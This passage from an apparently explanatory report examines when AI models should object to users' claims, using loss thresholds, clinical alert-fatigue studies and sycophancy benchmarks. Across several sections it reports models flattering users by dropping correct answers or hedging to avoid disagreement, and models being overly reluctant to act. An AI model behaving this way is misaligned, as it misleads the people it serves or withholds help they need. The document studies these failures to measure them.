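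Developers can also check whether a hedge reflects real doubt by varying what the user believes. One user could state that people use only 10% of their brains, another could deny it, and a third could ask whether it's true. If the model is unsure, it should express similar doubt to all three, with a modest adjustment for how much weight each user's opinion deserves. If it calls the claim a myth to the second and third users but finds some truth in it for the first, it is hedging to avoid disagreeing. This comparison works even when the developer can't reliably measure the model's confidence.

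The developer can also show the reply to people who haven't seen the model's estimate and ask which side the assistant is on and how sure it seems. Wu and colleagues asked their participants the first question. If readers guess 50% when the estimate was 89%, the hedge has hidden most of the model's confidence. The cause could be clumsy wording rather than a tendency to please the user, but attributing the belief to someone else would help separate the two.

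These tests need a claim that is true or false, so they would work for the 10% claim but only partly for the manager's view, which mixes a prediction about careers with a judgment about what commitment means. They also matter for training, because a reward that counts every cautious reply as sycophantic would teach a model to leave out real doubt, and a penalty that applies only to flat contradictions would teach it to hedge everything.

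## Raising doubts at low confidence when mentioning them is cheap

So far, the objection threshold has separated objecting from staying silent, but an assistant can also raise a doubt in hedged terms. People change their views less after a hedged remark than after a more confident one, so a hedge should lead fewer users to abandon correct claims. Hedging is therefore useful for doubts too weak to justify a correction.

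### Silence, a hedged mention or a firm objection

Let L be the loss if a wrong claim stands, and H the loss if the assistant talks a user out of a right one. After a remark, a user who is wrong gives way with probability a, and a user who is right gives way with probability b. The remark itself costs m, mostly in time and attention. If the claim has probability p of being wrong, silence loses pL on average, and speaking loses

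$$p(1-a)L + (1-p)\,bH + m$$

Some wrong users keep their claim, some right users give theirs up, and everyone has to read the remark. Speaking is at least as good as silence when

$$p \ge \frac{bH+m}{aL+bH}$$

Suppose H is 20, and the two kinds of remark have these effects:

| Remark | a | b | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged mention | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Firm objection | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

For a serious claim, with L = 100, the expected loss is 100p for silence, 59p + 2 for a hedged mention and 12p + 10 for a firm objection. The best action is the one with the lowest loss at the assistant's value of p:

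| Loss if a wrong claim stands | Stay silent | Hedge | Object firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100 | p below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.17 | above 0.17 |
| L = 5 | p below 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.89 | above 0.89 |

At p = 10% and L = 100, silence loses 10, a hedged mention 7.9 and a firm objection 11.2. An assistant that could only object firmly would say nothing here, because a firm objection is better than silence only once p reaches 11%. When L is 5, a doubt isn't worth mentioning even at p = 50%.

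These figures are illustrative. The values for a firm objection are close to what Jones and colleagues found when a persuasive chatbot argued with students, but no experiment has measured a and b for hedged mentions, and the result depends on them. If a hedge corrected only 10% of wrong users instead of 40%, a firm objection or silence would always be better than hedging at L = 100.

An assistant can also make a weak suspicion safer to voice by claiming less. Horvitz recommends that software give less precise help when it is less certain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week. Similarly, an assistant unsure of Indonesia's passport rule can say that many countries require six months' validity and suggest checking Indonesia's requirement.

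### Why the cost of a remark is not constant

Reading one remark takes little time. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge an alert about treating sinusitis. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% before the alert to 30% after it. The study compared two periods without randomising, but a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation because supportive care, the comparison measure, barely changed (66% and 71%).

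Hospital software shows many warnings of this kind, and clinicians dismiss most of them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings. On average, clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

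The usual explanation is alert fatigue, which means that people who get too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, start ignoring even the ones that matter. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test whether the number of alerts might overload clinicians, or whether clinicians might gradually stop noticing a familiar alert.

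The data fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, and clinicians who saw more patients were no less responsive. The study compared clinicians with one another, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

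If each extra remark really cuts the acceptance rate by 30%, then compared with users who get one remark, users who get three will accept about one and a half times as many, and users who get nine will accept only half as many. The decision to add a remark therefore has to account for the attention it takes from the others.

Suppose an assistant suspects, with 15% confidence, that a claim with L = 100 is wrong, and says so with a hedge. It also doubts a temple's founding date, with L = 5. If adding the second remark makes users 30% less likely to give way to the first, whether the users are right or wrong, the first remark prevents about 1.5 fewer units of loss. A hedge about the date then does about 2.5 units of harm instead of 1, and its confidence threshold passes 100%, so it is never worth adding. A firm correction would be worthwhile only if the assistant were more than 96% confident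 that the date was wrong.

The assistant could wait to mention the date until the user asks about the temple. Horvitz measured how long LookOut's users spent on an email before they wanted help with scheduling. They wanted more time with longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those.

By contrast, an assistant that ends every reply with the same caveat gives users no clue which reply needs checking, and every caveat after the first is a repeat. The trend in Ancker and colleagues' results is discouraging, but their clinicians typically saw about a quarter of their reminders more than once for the same patient, so the results can't show how people respond when every remark is a repeat.

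### What override rates leave out

A high override rate doesn't prove that alerts are useless or that clinicians are tired of them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because they know a good reason to make an exception. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five studies looked at patient outcomes.

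Researchers also rarely define alert fatigue precisely enough to measure it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found a working definition in only one. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A developer could test an assistant the same way by tracking whether users act on its correct objections less often as the total number of objections grows.

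Some alerts are very useful even though clinicians ignore most of them. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* tested alerts that suggested adding a missing diagnosis to a patient's record. Clinicians added the diagnosis in 22.1% of cases when they saw the alert, and in 2.3% when the software logged the alert without showing it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) covers 13 randomised trials, and eight of them found that alerts improved prescribing. Only three of the 13 reported effects on patients, and two of those found a benefit.

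Rare, specific alerts also seem to stay effective over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of them each year from 2020 to 2024, with no decline. By the study's counts, they accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before and 96% otherwise. This difference looks more like judgment than fatigue, since clinicians have some reason to continue a drug the patient has already tolerated.

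Checking doubts before voicing them can also help. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists reviewed 1,554 critical alerts and contacted the doctor about 38% of them. Doctors accepted 71% of the pharmacists' recommendations. The study had no comparison group of doctors who received the alerts directly, so it can't show how much the pharmacists' review improved acceptance. An assistant could do a similar check with a quick search before raising a doubt.

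*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts that didn't. This fits the assumption that mentioning a doubt tentatively takes less of the user's attention than objecting firmly, but corrects fewer mistakes.

### Speaking up in cockpits and operating theatres

People in aviation and surgery have worried more about missed objections. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) traces the "two-challenge rule" to accidents in which co-pilots failed to challenge the pilot in charge effectively. According to KevinMD (2013), a blog for physicians, the pilot who isn't flying first asks whether the other is aware of the aircraft's position or attitude. If the flying pilot doesn't acknowledge the question, the colleague challenges again, then takes control if there is still no acknowledgement.

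The rule is a form of graded assertiveness, which means starting with a mild question and becoming firmer in steps. This lets a junior raise a doubt before being sure enough to contradict a senior. Training courses often pair graded assertiveness with "advocacy/inquiry", in which the speaker states a concern and tries to learn how the other person sees the situation.

The evidence that such training works is mixed. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (2014), a literature review, found two studies in which interns and residents spoke up better after training. It also found three in which more participants felt able to speak up, which is weaker evidence than actually speaking up. But Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, tested a workshop in a randomised experiment with simulated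 operations, and it did not produce the hoped-for improvement.

It is harder to show that speaking up makes patients safer. *Speaking Up Is Related to Better Team Performance in Simulated Anesthesia Inductions* observed pairs of one nurse and one resident. Pairs that spoke up more also performed better technically, but skilled teams may find it easier to speak up. None of these studies compares a stepped challenge with one firm objection, so they don't show that the steps themselves help.

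Hospital software gives too many alerts, while junior doctors tend to speak up too little. KevinMD lists hierarchy, embarrassment and the fear of being wrong among the reasons staff stay silent. These make speaking up personally riskier for a junior doctor, which increases m and raises the threshold for speaking, even when a patient's life is at stake. An assistant has no career to protect, but training that rewards it for pleasing users can raise its threshold similarly.

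Whether people raise doubts also depends on the listener. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* criticises research for focusing on training juniors to be braver while neglecting how team leaders keep them silent. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* recommends training both speakers and listeners. Although developers can't train their users, they can let them say in advance which kinds of doubt they want to hear.

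Under the two-challenge rule, a pilot escalates when the other pilot fails to acknowledge a challenge, which is different from disagreeing with it. The three-action model supports this distinction. Suppose the assistant thinks a claim with L = 100 has a 15% chance of being wrong and mentions its doubt, and the user replies that she stands by the claim. With the figures above, 60% of users who are wrong and 95% of users who are right would reply this way, so by Bayes' rule the probability that she is wrong falls to 10%. A firm objection is better than silence only above 11%, so the assistant should drop the matter. If she hasn't reacted and may have missed the remark, the probability is still 15%, and the assistant should raise the doubt again, more plainly.

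Conversation has no close equivalent to taking control, but an assistant that acts for a user can pause before an irreversible step, such as paying for a non-refundable flight.

### Asking instead of objecting

A question can be less disruptive than an objection when the user has information that would settle the doubt. Suppose a nurse states a dose that is correct for an adult but dangerous for a child, and the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the patient is a child. The assistant can ask the patient's age. If the patient is an adult, the nurse has lost a few seconds and has no reason to doubt a correct dose.

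Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for when to ask. The value of a question is the expected gain in the best available action:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

V(b) is the expected value of the best action given what the assistant now believes, and V(b_y) is that expected value after it hears answer y. The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value outweighs the burden of asking.

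For the dose, with L = 100, the best action without asking a question is a hedged mention, which has an expected loss of 7.9. If the assistant asks and the nurse answers correctly, nine times in ten it can stay silent and lose nothing, and one time in ten it objects firmly and loses 22. The average loss is then 2.2, so asking reduces the expected loss by 5.7. With L = 5, asking would reduce it by only 0.2.

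To use the rule with a language model, Dong and colleagues have the model state probabilities, imagine possible answers and re-estimate the probabilities after each one. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one of those alternatives, the model asked questions until its confidence passed a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes.

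Dong and colleagues' method needs someone to set a penalty for asking each question and a value for each outcome, although they call it parameter-free. Their tasks involve information the user hasn't given, so they don't show how well a model could choose questions to test a user's claim.

How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else they have to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several AI agents that work for one person, who can answer only one question at a time and isn't always available. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search old records for it, ask the person or do other work. Their model has separate penalties for notifying the person, the time taken to answer, each search and delay.

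An agent with no other work should search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, and if it fails, the second has a 21% chance. If notifying the person is up to 1.5 times as burdensome as an answer, the agent should ask at once. If it is 3 times as burdensome, the agent should search once before asking. At 8 times, it should make three searches, and at 60 times, six. After asking, it should keep searching while it waits, as long as a search is still likely enough to succeed, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

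An agent that still has useful work to do may do better to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. Wang, Liu and Wang conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses human attention, and the same caution applies to counting an assistant's objections.

They compared policies on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Always asking, without searching first, did 30.9% worse on average than the best possible policy. The gap was 6.3% when the person was always available and 60.1% when they were available a quarter of the time. A policy that estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other came within 0.07% of the best.

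This supports looking a claim up before troubling a busy user, especially if a doubt would interrupt her. In a chat, where she is already reading the reply, mentioning the doubt hardly interrupts her. But in the model, the person's answers are always correct, and in its trial with real AI agents, a script that returned the right answer stood in for the person. An assistant that doubts a user's claim can't assume her answers will be correct. It should ask about things she can observe, such as the patient's age, and look up the rest.

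Whether a remark helps also depends on how hard it is for the user to judge. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models users who reject good suggestions because they are too hard to evaluate. In its simulations, an assistant that accounted for this difficulty did better when evaluation was the main obstacle. An objection that points to one line of the chart is easier to judge than one that questions the whole medication plan.

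### Rationing challenges by what depends on them

In a long task, an assistant may have doubts about dozens of claims, most of which don't matter to the outcome. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) proposes "premise governance" to choose among them. The assistant and the user keep a shared record of the premises behind a decision, with the evidence for each and a status of draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise is "load-bearing" if the planned action depends on it.

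The assistant should challenge a premise only if the pending decision depends on it, changing it would change the recommended action, and the likely benefit outweighs the time and effort of the interaction. It must also name the premise and suggest a way to resolve the doubt. A program outside the model blocks important actions until every premise they depend on is committed, unless the user overrides the block and accepts the risk, which is recorded.

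In Jain's example, a physics student scores 85% on drills about Newton's third law, above the target of 80%. The teacher is about to move on, but the student can't explain the law or apply it to swimming. The assistant challenges the premise that drill scores show real understanding, and suggests having the student explain the idea and try a slightly different problem. For the trip to Bali, the flight booking would depend on the passport's validity, but the temple's founding date wouldn't affect any decision.

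Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Jain's paper contains no experiment, only the illustration and predictions, such as faster decisions of equal quality and fewer cases of wrongly accepting or overriding the assistant's advice. It also gives no formula for the interaction cost or the point at which doubt should block an action. The three-action model could supply a threshold for each premise, given estimates of how users respond.

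The block could cause alert fatigue. A holiday booking depends on many premises, including dates, names, visas and prices, and most users won't want to confirm each one. If the program stops them every time, they may override it by habit, as clinicians may do with drug warnings. A developer could commit well-supported premises automatically and stop the user only when p is above the threshold and the action is hard to undo.

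## Measuring whether objections are well targeted

To find out whether an assistant challenges the right claims, a developer needs a set of users' claims that someone has already checked, including plenty that are right. Every claim then has one of four outcomes:

| | Assistant objects | Assistant doesn't object |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is wrong** | Correct objection (a hit) | Missed objection |
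| **The claim is right** | False objection (a false alarm) | Correct silence or agreement |

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates these outcomes with simple arithmetic. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 6, the model has disagreed correctly. If the user believes it is 6 and the model answers 5, the model has made a false objection.

Many sycophancy tests use only wrong claims and define the sycophancy rate as the share of those claims that the model accepts. An assistant that contradicts every claim therefore gets a perfect score of zero, the same score as one that objects only to errors.

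Some researchers include a few true claims to check whether a model disputes those too. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses eight true claims and eight false ones to test methods for making a model less agreeable, and with two of the methods the model answered correctly on all 16. That rules out a model that disagrees with everything, but eight true claims are too few to rule out much else. A model that wrongly disputes 31% of true claims would still dispute none of the eight about one time in twenty.

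### Hit rates, false alarms and precision

The hit rate is the share of wrong claims that the assistant objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right claims that it objects to. Precision is the share of its objections that are correct. Suppose users make 1,000 claims, 50 of which are wrong, and two assistants respond as follows:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% (45 of 50) | 70% (35 of 50) |
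| False-alarm rate | 10% (95 of 950) | 2% (19 of 950) |
| Total objections | 140 | 54 |
| Precision | 32% | 65% |
| Total loss if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 145 | 169 |
| Total loss if a miss is twice as bad | 105 | 49 |

A has a lower sycophancy rate than B (10% compared with 30%), but B has higher precision. Neither measure is enough to determine which is better. A misses ten fewer errors than B but makes 76 more false objections, so A does less harm only if a missed error is more than 7.6 times as bad as a false objection.

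### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why assistants object differently. One may be better at telling wrong claims from right ones, or it may just demand less evidence before objecting. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well it tells them apart, and the criterion, c, measures how much evidence it demands. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

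$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(2%) is −2.05. The formulas assume that the assistant's evidence against right claims and its evidence against wrong claims form two bell curves of the same width. d′ is the distance between their peaks, and c is the point at which the assistant starts objecting, measured from the midpoint between them. A positive c means the assistant is biased towards not objecting.

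A has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0, while B has a d′ of 2.58 and a c of 0.76. They are almost equally good at recognising errors, but B needs more evidence before it objects. A developer could therefore make either behave like the other by moving its threshold. An assistant that objected to 99% of wrong claims and 99% of right ones would have a d′ of zero.

The best criterion follows from the objection threshold. If π is the share of claims that are wrong, the assistant does the least harm with

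$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{missed}}}\right)$$

When 5% of claims are wrong and a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false objection, as with the drug dose, the two fractions cancel out and the best criterion is 0, the same as A's. If a missed error is only twice as bad, the best criterion is about 0.88, close to B's.

### Separating the two in language models

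*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to measure both quantities in language models. It begins with two models that resemble A and B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini. On When2Call, a test of when to use a software tool, they had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, with both kinds of case weighted equally. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, and Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

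Their own test, FLIPACT, contains 1,880 questions about whether using some tool is wise in a physical situation. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while a dehumidifier does the opposite. All four combinations require the same knowledge, so a model can't do well just by knowing what a humidifier is for. A fixed rule scores the evidence for acting, E, as how much closer the tool brings the room to normal, from −3 to +3. The researchers then fit a curve to how often each model answers "yes":

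$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(E-\tau)}}$$

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%, measures the criterion. A positive τ means the model is too reluctant to act.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Among those answering without step-by-step reasoning, 21 had a criterion that could be estimated precisely, and 18 of the 21 were too reluctant to act. Some of this reluctance could be a bias toward answering "no", so the researchers also asked questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means acting. The bias accounted for nearly all the reluctance in four of the 16 models they checked, and the other 12 remained reluctant without it.

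They then moved the criterion in four models by steering each model's hidden states towards "yes" and training an unsteered copy to imitate the result. All four copies became more ready to act. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, although a meaningful change remains possible for two of them. Accuracy on FLIPACT rose by one to five percentage points because all four models had been too reluctant to act. On other tests where a model was already too ready to act, the same training mostly lowered its accuracy or left it about the same.

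Training on the correct answers had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on FLIPACT by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over reliably to other tests. Making a model object more often may therefore be easier than making it better at recognising errors.

FLIPACT has no user to contradict and doesn't vary the stakes, so its results are little evidence of how a model objects. A model that hesitates to recommend a humidifier might still correct people freely. A model's criterion on FLIPACT didn't even predict its criterion on three of four other tests of when to act. Developers will have to measure the criterion directly on objections.

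The method is more useful than the figures. Telling a model to be blunter, or training it to agree less, could raise the hit rate just by lowering its criterion for objecting, and only a test that includes correct claims would reveal this. Beigi and colleagues found low acceptance of valid corrections after anti-sycophancy fine-tuning, which looks like such a shift.

Two of the study's other results show how d′ can mislead. On one outside test, moving Qwen3-8B's criterion a long way raised its d′ by 0.72, while its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the criterion, fell slightly. The apparent gain in sensitivity probably arose because the evidence didn't form two bell curves of equal width. A developer who records the model's confidence can catch this by also calculating AUROC.

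The criterion also depends on which replies the test allows. JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of text, had a criterion of −1.15 on When2Call when it could only judge whether to use the tool, and 0.02 when it could also ask a question or decline. Similarly, an assistant that would normally hedge when it has a weak doubt may look far too eager to object in a test that allows only a flat objection or silence.

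### Measures used on users' claims

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro maths and medical questions, then challenged wrong answers with correct rebuttals and right answers with incorrect ones. They call a change from a wrong answer to a right one "progressive sycophancy" and the reverse "regressive sycophancy". The study's headline sycophancy rate of 58.2% combines progressive changes (43.5% of cases) and regressive ones (14.7%), so in about three-quarters of the "sycophantic" cases the model accepted a valid correction.

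Adding progressive and regressive changes together hides how often a model corrects a wrong answer and how often it abandons a right one, which is what a developer most needs to know. Fanous and colleagues found that simple rebuttals produced the most progressive changes, while rebuttals with citations produced the most regressive ones. Both rates are shares of all cases, so before using them in Lee's break-even rule, a developer must divide the progressive rate by the share of answers that were initially wrong and the regressive rate by the share that were initially right. Yang and colleagues used SycEval to follow models through training but focused on regressive changes, so their figures can't show whether a model that abandons fewer right answers also accepts fewer valid corrections.

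*FIGS* (2026) uses a judge model to classify reversals by what prompted them. A reversal is marked as sycophantic if the assistant moves towards the user's view after the user applies pressure without giving new reasons. This fits the objection rule better than counting every reversal, though an objection without reasons is also evidence that the assistant is wrong if the user is usually right.

*PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, asking each question once plainly and once with a supposed expert endorsing a wrong option. GPT-5 adopted the expert's answer 4% of the time and Qwen 2.5 1.5B 94% of the time. The study also used token probabilities to measure how likely each model was to choose each option. In GPT-4, which adopted the expert's answer 80% of the time, the probability of the right option fell by an average of 0.51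 and that of the endorsed option rose by 0.69.

PARROT sorts the before-and-after answers into eight categories, which separate cases where the model gave up a right answer for the expert's from cases where it gave up a different wrong one. GPT-4 gave the expert's answer on 80% of questions. It gave up a right answer to do so on 54% of questions and a different wrong answer on 17%. But the expert was always wrong, so a model that ignored users completely would look very robust.

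Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure how far a model's reply leans towards the user's opinion, without requiring the model to change sides. They wrote 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, with users ranging from sceptical to convinced. Two judge models estimated the probability that each user seemed to give the claim, v, and the probability that each reply expressed, r. For each claim, the researchers then fitted the line

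$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The Pander Score is the average slope β multiplied by 100. If a model with a score of 28 expresses 50% to a neutral user, it will express about 60% to one who seems 80% sure of the claim and 40% to one who seems 20% sure. With a score of 70, the figures are 73% and 27%. These were the scores of five leading models in August 2026:

| Model | User discusses the claim | User assigns a task that assumes it |
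|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models tested deferred more when the user assigned a task. The traveller who asks for a Bali itinerary and mentions her passport in passing is assigning a task, so testing models only by asking whether claims are true would understate how often they let such remarks stand. For tasks, the score includes only prompts where the judges were at least 90% sure that the truth mattered. This threshold excludes harmless requests, such as talking points for a debate, but the score doesn't measure whether a model objects more when more is at stake.

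The Pander Score also doesn't measure whether the replies are right. Botas and colleagues warn that a model with rigid beliefs could score well even if it ignored new evidence. The measure in *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) has the same limitation, since it compares a model's answers after opposite nudges on questions with no agreed answer. It can still detect a model that moves away from the user's view, as Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to do when a user expressed certainty about a debate question.

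### Testing both sides of a claim

A model may agree with a user without being sycophantic, because it would favor the same view whatever the user said. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for this by having users take each side of 25 topics in separate conversations with Llama 3 8B. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and rejected the opposite view about as often, so it had a stable preference for books. But on seven topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average.

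Buchan also tested a common method for reducing sycophancy, steering the model's hidden states away from agreement. This greatly reduced agreement on the topics where the model had agreed with everyone, but it also cut agreement with well-established facts, including that the Earth is round, by 20%. The model had already rejected nearly all of the corresponding falsehoods, so on those topics the steering added false alarms and no hits. A test with only false statements would not have shown this drop. The study covers one small, old model that had to begin its answer with "yes" or "no".

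*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* does the same on a much larger scale, with 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real web searches. For each question, one user believes the answer is yes and another believes it is no. The models could also reply "uncertain". Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 12.1% of its right answers to the user's wrong one and another 18.4% to "uncertain", so a test that counted only wrong answers would have missed most of these changes.

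Telling Qwen-Plus to judge independently raised its accuracy when users were mistaken by up to 7.2 percentage points. The same instruction didn't raise accuracy for DeepSeek or Doubao, partly because some of their right answers changed to "uncertain". Such an instruction can lower the sycophancy rate without increasing how often a model corrects mistaken users.

### Deciding whether a reply is an objection

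Ordinary replies are harder to score than a "yes" or "no". *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labels individual phrases in seven models' replies to students and professors who wanted reading material about a false statement. Although 65.3% of the replies contained some pushback, typically fewer than half of those included an explicit statement that the claim was wrong. In 29.4% of all replies, the model mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, which usually came first. In an experiment with 300 people, readers sometimes took replies with pushback as neutral or even as agreement. A developer who counts every phrase of doubt as a successful challenge will overestimate how many users were warned.

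The reverse error is to mistake a polite reply for a concession. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models and labelled the 32,340 replies separately for what happened to the original claim, whom the model treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it gave. The models apologised to, praised or otherwise sided with the user in 85% of replies but kept their claim in 65%. Even when they apologised outright, they kept it 59% of the time.

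This taxonomy classifies replies but doesn't measure whether they were appropriate. About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were right, so nearly all the users who disputed them were wrong, and the best policy on those questions was almost always to keep the original answer. The labels are also somewhat subjective. Two people choosing between "maintained", "modified", "abandoned" and "replaced" agreed only moderately, but they agreed more often on whether the model had broadly kept or dropped its claim. Developers would probably do better to score that simpler distinction.

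None of these measures covers everything that the objection rule needs:

| Measure | Are some users right? | Do the stakes vary? | Does it record confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, from Fanous and colleagues | Yes, whenever the model was wrong | No | No |
| PARROT, from Çelebi and colleagues | No | No | Yes, from token probabilities |
| Pander Score, from Botas and colleagues | Yes, but it doesn't score correctness | No, though it screens for prompts where truth matters | Only as the reply expresses it |
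| Dual-stance evaluation, from Buchan | Yes, on factual topics | No | No |
| Chinese search questions, from *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* | Yes, half of those who state a belief | No | Only through the "uncertain" option |
| Authority taxonomy, from Alnasser and colleagues | Very few on factual questions | Subjects vary, but not the stakes of a given claim | No |

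### A test that covers all three

A developer could combine the best features of these tests:

1. Pair each wrong claim with a right one that requires similar knowledge, such as the same remark about a passport for a trip to Bali and for one to London.
2. Put each claim in a high-stakes conversation and a low-stakes one, as with the nurse and the novelist who state the same dose.
3. Have some users ask about the claim and others mention it while requesting a task.
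4. Before the model sees the user's opinion, ask it in a fresh conversation for the probability that the claim is wrong, and store the answer.
5. Show each reply to readers who don't know whether the claim is right, and have them record silence, a hedged doubt or a firm objection.

The developer then calculates d′ and c separately for high and low stakes, counting a hedged doubt as an objection, and reports firm objections separately. Sensitivity should be about the same at both levels, but the criterion should be lower when the stakes are high. If d′ is 2.57 and the objection thresholds are 5% and 80%, the criterion should differ by about 1.7 between the two levels, according to the formula for c*. If a model's criterion hardly changes, its objections don't reflect the stakes, even if its sycophancy rate is low.

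The stored probabilities help the developer find out why objections are poorly targeted. The developer can have a program apply the correct threshold to them, after adjusting for the user's reliability, and calculate how much harm the resulting objections would do. If the program does much better than the model, the model's objections aren't following its confidence estimates. If both do badly, the estimates themselves are poor.

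Most of the test claims should be right, because false-alarm rates are low and measuring them precisely takes many right claims. With 200 right claims, an estimated false-alarm rate of 2% has a standard error of one percentage point. In the original example, B's precision would be 79% if its true false-alarm rate were 1%, and 55% if it were 3%. With 2,000 right claims, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points.

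### The unknown share of wrong claims

A test designer chooses how many claims are wrong, but nobody chooses this in real use. Hit and false-alarm rates can stay the same while precision changes enormously:

| Share of users' claims that are wrong | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 26% |
| 5% | 32% | 65% |
| 20% | 69% | 90% |

The best criterion also depends on the share of claims that are wrong. For drug doses, A's criterion of 0 is ideal if 5% of claims are wrong. In a test where half are wrong, the ideal is about −1.15, so an assistant well suited to real users would look far too reluctant to object.

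Estimating the real share requires checking a random sample of users' claims. Checking only the claims the assistant objected to would measure its precision but not how many errors it missed. B doesn't object to 946 of the 1,000 claims, and 15 of those 946 (1.6%) are wrong. To estimate that percentage with a standard error of half a percentage point, someone would have to check about 630 claims that B didn't object to.

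A developer can't check many claims, such as where the user's sister lives, and the ones that are easy to check may not be typical. It is also unclear what counts as a claim. The traveller's remark about her passport contains one explicit claim, but her request for an itinerary may assume several others about visas, flights and the weather. The share of wrong claims will also vary between subjects, so a single average could be badly wrong for medicine. Until a developer has checked samples from each subject, it can report hit and false-alarm rates from a test, but it should give precision for a range of plausible shares of wrong claims.
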